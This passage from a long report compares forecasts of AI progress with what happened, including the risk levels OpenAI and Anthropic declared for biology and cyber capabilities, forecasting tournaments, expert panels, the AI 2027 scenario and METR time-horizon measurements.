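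Metaculus, a public forecasting platform that carried the same questions, resolved those on cybersecurity and autonomy as Yes. In July 2026, half a year after the deadline, it still showed the chemical and biological question as open, at 10%.

The organisers' decision to resolve the question as Yes is defensible, since the old and new definitions of High both depend on whether a model meaningfully helps people with little training to cause serious harm. But a resolution rule is supposed to be fixed in advance, and Lifland, who was in charge of these decisions, had to apply one based on a framework that no longer existed. Because of that role, he kept his own leaderboard entry anonymous.

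### How the levels rose

Two of the risk levels rose quickly. OpenAI rated its Deep Research system Medium for cybersecurity and o3-mini Medium for autonomy before it replaced the framework in April 2025. The new framework dropped persuasion, so the organisers had to void the question about it. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse.

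OpenAI's biological risk level took longer to rise. In its report on Deep Research, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. In April 2025 it judged that o3 and o4-mini were still below High in every category. On 17 July it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) calls this decision precautionary and acknowledges that the company has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, which was its definition of High. Fortune (2025) quotes one OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the associated safeguards. In August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High on the same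 precautionary basis.

Anthropic had made a similar decision two months before ChatGPT agent, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections against theft and misuse, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. It had not established that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had done for earlier models. Two companies reaching the same position within two months suggests that they could no longer rule out these risks with their tests, but it does not show that either model was dangerous.

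The published test results also don't explain why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High and o3 lower. According to AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, the two performed similarly on OpenAI's tests. ChatGPT agent's extra tools may have mattered, since an assistant that can search and run code is more useful in practice than one that only answers questions, and OpenAI regards its tests as a lower bound on what a model can do. Or OpenAI may have become less willing to accept uncertainty about a model's risk.

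Epoch AI concludes too firmly that forecasters were wrong to doubt that models would give non-experts meaningful help, citing GPT-5.2 as a model that seems to have met the bar. OpenAI had said in July and August that it had no proof of such help, and Active Site's trial found no clear benefit to novices from mid-2025 models. The trial could not rule out a moderate benefit, though, and did not test GPT-5.2. A respondent who gave 30% because she doubted that AI would help beginners may therefore have been right about beginners and still scored 0.49.

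Epoch AI also compares this miss to the one in the virology survey, where a model had matched a team of virologists on a test that both had taken. But the only certain event in this case was a company's decision, which even AI Digest's readers, with their short timelines, had thought unlikely.

### What a precautionary declaration settles

Once a company can declare a risk level as a precaution, the date it does so no longer has to match the date a model gains the capability. As a made-up example, suppose a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its April model has crossed a threshold, a 10% chance for its July model, and a 50% chance for the one it releases the following summer. If it declares the level at 10%, it will do so in July, a year before it thinks the odds reach 50%. A forecaster who assumed the company would wait for proof would be a year late, even with a perfect understanding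 of the models. Someone who knew how much doubt the company would tolerate could get the date right without knowing much biology.

Respondents considered OpenAI's motives, but Epoch AI suspects that they overrated its incentive to underreport. A higher level brings expensive safeguards and more scrutiny, but a company that declares it early is less exposed to blame if someone misuses the model and can expect praise from safety groups. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, lists the High rating without definitive evidence among the practices other developers should copy. Outsiders have little means of checking the company's word. *ChatGPT Agent* describes a claim to have met OpenAI's standard for the security measures that go with the rating as "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

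NTI is right that this is sensible policy, because a company that waited for proof from a laboratory trial would probably get it long after releasing the model. But a declaration made under uncertainty is a poor way to settle a forecast about what a model can do. Two separate questions would work better: whether a named company will treat a model as High by a given date, and whether a trial of a stated size will find that a stated share of novices succeed with AI. Answers to the first help governments plan by indicating when safeguards will come into force, but only the second concerns how many more people could do the work with AI.

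OpenAI has since extended the practice to cybersecurity. Between August and November 2025, its models' score on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% to 76%, and the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, Axios reported. On 7 August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. It later classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical, the top level, less than two years after the cybersecurity category stood at Low in January 2025.

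Outsiders can check claims about a model's hacking ability more easily than claims about its biological capabilities. They can run the model on a cyber range, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra, or test it against real software.

The definition of Critical also changed. In 2023, a model could qualify by writing working exploits for unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. By 2026, exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" were enough. Forecasts made in 2023 of when a model would reach Critical were therefore about a harder achievement than the one OpenAI eventually declared.

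### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again and closed it on 25 January 2026. The announcement lists benchmark scores, revenues, uplift and public opinion as subjects, but not company risk levels. The organisers published the announcement before the survey closed, so it contains no median answers. Nobody can score the answers until after 31 December 2026.

Manifold, a prediction market, copied some of the questions. Its traders are not the survey's respondents, but its odds give a rough idea of what interested people expected. One question is about the best score on OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of research and engineering problems that had delayed OpenAI's staff. The score is relevant to danger because a model that can do AI research could speed up the development of its successors. The odds in *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*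 imply a median a little under 40%. The question has the same weakness as those about risk levels, since it resolves as ambiguous if OpenAI publishes no result in 2026, and the latest official version counts if OpenAI changes the problems.

The other question, which does not depend on a developer's announcement, is how fast METR's time horizon for software tasks is doubling. The odds in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* imply a median just under four months. Cotra forecast slower growth. She expected the longest task that a model completes with a 50% success rate to grow from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours by the end of 2026, which means doubling every five or six months.

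The expert panel expected even slower progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. Both forecasts imply a doubling about every seven months. METR added Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so many of the panel's answers may predate that update.

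## Forecasts of AI progress in general

Forecasters have also underestimated how quickly AI would gain abilities that aren't considered dangerous, such as solving olympiad problems or answering questions about long texts. Their underestimates of AI progress in virology and hacking therefore look like part of a wider error about AI. However, the same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, and for more than a year AI progress lagged behind the best-known scenario of rapid advances.

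### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and stopped taking forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

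By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. On four of them, AI results were much better than most participants expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
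| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, an observer who had trusted the groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to one. If all four came from a single surprise about language models, the odds are closer to three to one. Such surprises first appeared in contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised between 2021 and 2023, in which hired forecasters underestimated models' scores on some of the same tests.

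Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. The experts expected more of new technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

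So forecasters don't underrate every new technology, and an earlier tournament suggests that they don't even underrate everything about AI. The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, so they are weak evidence about AI, but the errors on benchmarks all fit the later pattern.

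The institute also found that the most accurate participants in its own tournament did not hold distinctive views about catastrophe by 2100. Every correlation between accuracy and long-run risk estimates was close to zero. Comparing accuracy scores therefore cannot yet settle the dispute about AI's long-run risk. The scores also include questions on hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, and a person's record on those may reveal little about their judgment of AI. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

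### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute's newer project, which also produced the cybercrime forecasts, asks the same people questions about AI every month or so. Murphy and colleagues chose its 339 experts because they are the kind of people policymakers consult: heavily cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote out their reasons.

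Surveying the same people repeatedly, rather than a new sample each time, lets researchers see whether individuals change their minds. Sarma and colleagues note that the median predicted date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys of AI researchers. The change could reflect new evidence, or it could reflect the old habit of predicting that human-level AI is 15 to 25 years away.

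When the panel launched in 2025, its median expert expected far slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who were predicting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Models have already passed, or nearly passed, several of the panel's forecasts.

| Question | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% by about the end of 2025 |
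| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task completed at an 80% success rate | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, but formal validation could take several years |

The programming forecast was the quickest to fail. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the level the median expert had expected for the end of 2030. But a reader commented on the post that the relevant set contains only 15 problems. The four best models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that could solve 20% of such problems in the long run would get five or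 more right about one time in six. Since the question counts the best score by any model, some luck was likely to push the result up, and forecasters should have allowed for it. The forecast was still too low, but "five years early" overstates how much the models had improved.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts for the panel, gives a higher figure for the same benchmark in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of 15 problems. The institute's figure is a minimum, so both can be correct. The panel's forecast for 2026 was too low under either figure.

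The FrontierMath figure of 94% also comes from Todd. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030. On software tasks, models would have had to improve by only 10% in the last eight months of 2026 to reach the experts' median forecast for the end of the year. Todd had forecast about 6 hours for the end of the year, and he thinks that forecast is on track.

The mathematics forecasts were the furthest off. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports the experts' forecast as 20% by 2030. According to Todd, a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of this kind. Todd calls his own estimate, 7% by December 2027, "woefully off", and it was as a forecast of what AI could do. But if he was answering the panel's question, his 7% will probably score well, because the prize rules prevent a 2026 proof from counting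 by then. The experts' 20% is less likely to score well, and its Brier score will be 0.64 if the question resolves as Yes by 2030.

In one of Todd's examples, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues explain that respondents saw a starting value of 2% for November 2024, from an early version of a paper whose later version implied 4.1%. Respondents thus expected AI's share of work to double in about a year. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series as the 4.1%, the share grew by about 40%, so respondents overestimated growth and their forecast was too low only because the starting value was. An outdated starting score also misled respondents on the hacking benchmark in the AI Digest survey.

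### How panelists have changed their minds

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. It used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expert's rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster's from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the two groups narrowed by about half in nine months. The public's answers barely changed.

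These changes are modest, given how quickly the participants' benchmark forecasts had gone wrong. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. This isn't necessarily stubbornness, since a panelist may accept that models are better at mathematics than she thought and still doubt that this will change society much by 2040. Todd notes that AI has so far had no large effects on GDP or employment.

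The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top 10% at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The institute's headline date is 2050, but it is conditional on such a system appearing before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that condition, the median expert's probability is about 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% around 2057.

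### Objections to the panel's questions

One question in the first survey drew a lot of criticism. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress up to 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" gives the same answer as one who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will. The institute changed the wording in its paper after critics pointed this out. The same ambiguity affects any comparison between the 23% and a company leader's confident prediction.

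Critics also objected that the "slow" scenario described progress that was too fast, which left respondents who expected less with no option to choose. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. The institute replied that respondents only had to pick the closest match. The objection now looks weak on programming, though not on robots. By February 2026, METR's best estimate was that a model could complete half of its 12-hour software tasks.

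A third complaint concerned the institute's February 2026 summary, which called superforecasters the most "bullish" group on AI's ability to forecast. Their median date for AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that many superforecasters expected AI to win early because of how the test works. The human score dates from 2024, and many questions concern weather, sport or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. So many AI systems also take part that one might beat the human score by chance.

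Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the matter, but its complaint is fair because the summary left out these reservations, which were in the full report. Still, the date now looks late, if anything. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recounts that by July the institute had announced that AI was probably level with skilled forecasters on the benchmark. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in a separate contest, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the professionals had led by 20. However, four of the professionals still individually beat every AI system.

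### The forecast that ran ahead: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Dean's hacking forecast accompanied, gives many figures for specific dates, so it can be checked against what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. They later raised this to about 75% using data up to July 2026, and in August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%.

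At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its progress takes about a year and a half. In the scenario, AI advances from automating all programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the pace, this advance would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation at 75% gives roughly August 2027 to late 2028. They expected further delay because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

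Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. The scenario had a model scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted. Progress on time horizons was 104% of the predicted pace when compared with the forecast the authors' model should have produced, and 66% when compared with the curve they published, which contained an error. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February rather than 65%. The authors preferred the lower figure, so bias in their own favour is unlikely to explain the grade.

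Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the course of events its writers thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Even if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, those median dates could therefore turn out to be about right, or later than what happens.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed direction in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. (This Halstead is not the co-author of the worm survey.) They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

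Their main reason was a METR assessment of Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. AI progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7), which the forecasters calculate is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, from August, had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

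The estimate is much less certain than the revision suggests. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. If AI's share stays at 80%, its contribution could then be a speed-up of anywhere from 8% to 150%. METR acknowledges that the 80% is a guess. METR also concluded that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report omits the evidence for this. Lifland and colleagues tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, though at least one also relied on Anthropic's own figures.

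The five-month figure covers only AI's effect on AI research, one of the areas that lagged behind the scenario in February, while the 70–90% grade covers many quantities. The revision therefore does not mean that progress has caught up with the whole scenario. But if METR's estimate is right, AI's effect on AI research matters most for what follows, because it determines how quickly everything else improves.

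### Ajeya Cotra's two scorings

Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she guessed the year-end figure would be more than 100 hours. She reported that Opus 4.6, released in February, had reached about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, up from about five for the best model in mid-January.

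She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once. She doubted that her METR colleagues could build new tasks hard enough to measure models for the rest of the year. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that such abilities were getting harder to measure. Her forecast of 24 hours is almost certainly too low, but it may never be scored exactly.

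In August she scored ten other predictions on Planned Obsolescence. In each of five fields, she had named one task she thought AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of 2026 and a harder one she gave a 20% chance.

| Field | 80% task | 20% task |
|---|---|---|
| Game play | Beaten: models finished two Pokémon games | Not yet |
| Logistics | Unclear: plan a child's birthday party | Far off: plan a wedding for 100 guests |
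| Video | Not yet, but on track | Not yet |
| Game design | Probably beaten | Not yet |
| Mathematics | Beaten: perfect scores at the 2026 olympiad | Arguably beaten: publishable research |

She concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, but the table suggests a smaller gap. If her probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August, it had completed about three easier tasks and arguably one harder one. That is somewhat ahead of schedule, but with four and a half months left, the final count could still be close to her prediction. Two AI models helped her with the scoring, and she notes that her tasks may have favoured AI because she chose ones that were easy to specify.

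The differences between areas matter more than the average. AI progressed much faster than she expected in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong, but not in planning events for other people. A wedding planner has to deal with caterers who don't reply and guests who change their minds. A novice in a laboratory faces a similar difficulty when cells die for no obvious reason.

### Who came closest, and whether a straight line did better

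Todd's comparison covers the 18 months to October 2026. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He found that only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that what they said would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

The 2022 tournament supports the first part of this ranking, but the panel's more recent answers do not. By spring 2026, superforecasters often expected faster progress than experts did. They expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks at an 80% success rate by 2028, while the median expert's date was 2030. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. The public did expect the slowest progress, with a median of 2037 for the eight-hour tasks.

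The accuracy of company leaders is the hardest to judge because they rarely state probabilities or agree on a resolution rule, so a sympathetic reader can count a near miss as a success. Their largest claims, that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 at the latest, are not yet due. They also know about unreleased models and influence when those models come out. Even so, company leaders, who have products to sell, came closer than forecasters chosen for their accuracy, which is uncomfortable for the forecasting profession.

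A simple extrapolation might have been more accurate than all the forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, neither individuals nor the group's median forecast did better than a formula that continued the current trend, even though the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant. Many of those questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit this kind of formula. AI progress is harder for it to predict because it is faster.

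Todd thinks one of his mistakes was to add percentage points where he should have multiplied, because on a steady trend, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Scores can't keep doubling near the top of a test, so there it makes more sense to multiply the odds (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). On FrontierMath, the best score was 2% in November 2024 and 40.7% at the end of 2025, so the odds grew about 34-fold in 13 months. Nine more months at that rate would have given 89% in September 2026, close to the actual 94%.

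But this line is easy to draw in hindsight. Starting it only a few weeks later, from the roughly 25% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, gives just 54% for September 2026. The choice of starting point matters more than the method. Even the slower line reaches 75% around the start of 2028, about three years before the end of 2030.

Cotra and Todd both had to decide how much weight to give recent, faster progress. The trend in software time horizons from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 because recent progress looked faster, but that was still too low. Todd often placed his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the one since 2024, and the faster trend held. The midpoint was reasonable given the uncertainty, but both would have done better by trusting the recent data. AISI faced the same problem when its estimate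 of the doubling time for hacking fell from 8 months to 4.7. On AI forecasting ability, people who extended the trend were more accurate than the panel. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027.

Extrapolation needs a series of past measurements, and many of the outcomes that matter for safety have none. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the people with the best records of forecasting AI earned them by taking trend graphs seriously, and that they have done much worse on politics and culture. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of its technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves before answering, but most of its political and cultural ones failed. How many people would use a capable model to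 attack someone, and how quickly a government would respond, are closer to political and cultural questions.

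## Where the studies agree, where they conflict, and why forecasts missed

Few forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities have reached their target dates. The table below compares the main ones and two forecasts about AI progress in general: the 2022 tournament and the time horizon for software tasks.

| What people forecast | Experts (or others, where stated) | Superforecasters | Outcome | Error | How firmly settled |
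|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When AI matches the best of five virology teams on the VCT | After 2030 | After 2030 | April 2025 | Too late | Firmly |
| When AI reaches Elite Exploit Uplift | 2031 | 2029 | No study has tested it, but models now write far better exploits | Probably too late | Open |
| Share of novices with AI who finish three laboratory tasks | 40% (virologists) | 16% | 5.2% | Too high | Firmly, for mid-2025 models |
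| Average probability, in 2022, of four AI results that later happened | 24.6% | 9.7% | All four happened by July 2025 | Too low | Firmly |
| Longest software task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too low | Open until 31 December |
| Best Cybench score by the end of 2025 | 62% (AI Digest's volunteers) | Not asked separately | 82% | Too low | Firmly |
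| Chance that OpenAI rates a model High for chemical and biological risk by the end of 2025 | 30% (AI Digest's volunteers) | Not asked separately | Rated High in July 2025 | Too low | Disputed, because OpenAI had changed its definitions |
| Chance of a disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack by a state before July 2026 | 4% (public platform) | Not asked separately | None publicly established | None visible | Weakly |

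Only the first five rows give separate forecasts for experts and superforecasters. Two of those questions are still open, and both groups' forecasts for the VCT were years too late. The laboratory trial and the 2022 tournament are therefore the only firm comparisons between the groups. Superforecasters were closer in the laboratory trial, and experts were closer in the tournament.

### Early on tests, low in the laboratory

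Models mostly reached test scores sooner than people forecast, and OpenAI also raised its risk levels sooner, but novices in the laboratory got less help from them than forecast. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict.

Epoch AI points out that revenue may be an exception. AI Digest's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Todd reports that superforecasters also guessed too low for 2026, expecting $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of the year, and that the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Customers presumably pay for models because they find them useful.

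The evidence that AI helps people less than expected comes from laboratory work and may not apply to help from AI in general. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that people with limited training in biology performed at or above expert level when they used AI for biology tasks on a computer. Nobody seems to have published a forecast of that result, so it can't be used to judge forecasters' accuracy.

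So a better dividing line may be whether an outcome depends on anything outside the computer. Several of the forecasts that were too high were about outcomes that do. AI Digest's respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Kokotajlo expected AI to cause a surge of propaganda and to shift people's political views. According to Nardo, he now says that the surge was smaller than he had feared and that he was probably wrong about persuasion.

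This line has exceptions too. Revenue depends on customers, but it beat the forecasts. AI research happens mostly on computers, yet AI sped it up less than *AI 2027* had predicted for 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo say the shortfall is mainly because they have since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

The choice between the two rules matters most for hacking. If Patel is right, moderately skilled hackers will get much less help from AI than the cyber-range results suggest, just as novices in the lab got much less than the VCT suggested. If the second rule is right, hackers will get that help about as soon as models reach those scores, because the work is all done on a computer. The second rule seems more likely for hacking, but nobody has run a study that would settle it.

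### Experts against superforecasters

The superforecasters gave the lower number in both of the firm comparisons. A general habit of expecting less to happen would explain both results, even if neither group had special insight into AI or laboratory work.

Superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did in the 2022 tournament, which could have suggested that experts were the better guide to AI, but this pattern may no longer hold. In the exploit survey, which began in mid-2025, superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts, and by spring 2026 they also expected faster progress on software tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel how important AI will be by 2040. The most common answer among superforecasters in the first survey was that AI would be about as important as credit cards. Nine months later, it was that AI would be about as important as electricity.

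Even on test scores, experts haven't always been more accurate than generalist forecasters. In Jacob Steinhardt's contests between 2021 and 2023, experts predicted lower scores than the generalists did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Models scored higher than both groups predicted.

Forecasts differ more within the expert and superforecaster groups than between them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a best score of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) by the end of 2030, while a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. By Todd's figures, models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Some panelists were nearly right, but the median did not reflect their forecasts, and nobody could have known in advance which panelists to trust.

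Combining forecasts has nevertheless improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups. In the 2022 tournament, the gain in accuracy from taking the median was more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups of participants. The Forecasting Research Institute found that a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than experts or superforecasters, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Accuracy seems to depend much more on whether forecasters have some relevant skill or knowledge than on which kind they have.

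### Out-of-date knowledge of current models

The explanation that forecasters started from outdated scores has the best evidence, because anyone can test it by substituting the correct scores and checking whether the error shrinks. On the VCT, using the scores of models already on sale would have removed most of the error. On Cybench, using the correct starting score would have removed about half.

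Revenue is a third case. AI Digest told respondents that the three companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, based partly on an August figure for OpenAI, but the total by the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies 3.4-fold growth from $4.7 billion. The same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, which removes about two-fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth. Many respondents wrote that they had extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, and revenue grew 4.8-fold.

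Outdated knowledge can't explain every miss. Some respondents forecast SWE-bench Verified from an old best score of 55%, when o3 had already reached 71.7%. This should have lowered the median forecast, but it was still seven points too high. Respondents to the exploit survey were also right about what models could do at the time they answered.

Forecasters can also overestimate AI's current effects, as *AI 2027* did when it estimated how much AI helps researchers. People who haven't looked at public test scores tend to guess them too low. How much a model helps someone is harder to observe, so people may infer it from the scores and guess too high.

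### Mixing an old trend with a new one

Todd says a big reason his forecasts were too slow was his habit of forecasting halfway between the slower trend and the faster one. He says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and did better afterwards. His later forecast of about six hours for the software time horizon does look better than the panel's 3.5 hours. But this is one forecaster's account of a handful of forecasts, and he thinks one of them, $225 billion of revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high.

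A mistake about the trend also explains why forecasts for 2030 have fared worse than many forecasts for the following year, because the error grows over time. AISI revised its estimate of the doubling time for AI hacking ability from 8 months to 4.7. The faster trend gives a level about twice as high as the slower one after one year, and about 18 times as high after four.

Some forecasters didn't use a trend at all, like the Cybench respondents who just remarked that the test was hard. Others, like those who extrapolated revenue, used a real trend that then sped up. Only fairly careful forecasters can make the mistake of mixing two trends, and it probably accounts for a small share of the errors in large surveys.

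### Treating percentages as a straight line

Todd also admitted adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. This mistake should make forecasts too low when a score starts low, and too high when it starts near the top, where each extra point takes longer.

AI Digest's results fit this well. The median forecast was clearly too low on Cybench and OSWorld, which had low starting scores, and clearly too high only on SWE-bench Verified, which had the highest starting score.

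The forecasters' written reasons fit the straight-line explanation less well. Some of the people who overestimated SWE-bench Verified argued that scores rise quickly once a test reaches the steep part of an S-shaped curve. Todd's own FrontierMath forecasts don't look like straight-line thinking either. They had roughly the right shape but rose far too slowly. He predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. In odds, that is growth of nearly 70 times in four years, or about three times a year. The actual odds grew about 34 times in 13 months.

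### Expecting hard tests to stay hard

Respondents who called Cybench hard were right, but they may have overestimated how long it would stay hard for models. Todd similarly says he didn't expect models to max out FrontierMath so quickly. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, which is partly why he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

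Sarma and colleagues note that models often saturate leading benchmarks within two years of release. Forecasters who used this base rate would have predicted higher scores on Cybench and FrontierMath.

Several respondents forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, pointing out that companies work hard to improve their scores on it. The median forecast was 88%, but the best single model reached only 80.9%. Epoch AI found that the models it had run could together solve 87% of the problems. It is unsure why the best model fell short and thinks this may have been chance.

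### Expecting companies to keep quiet

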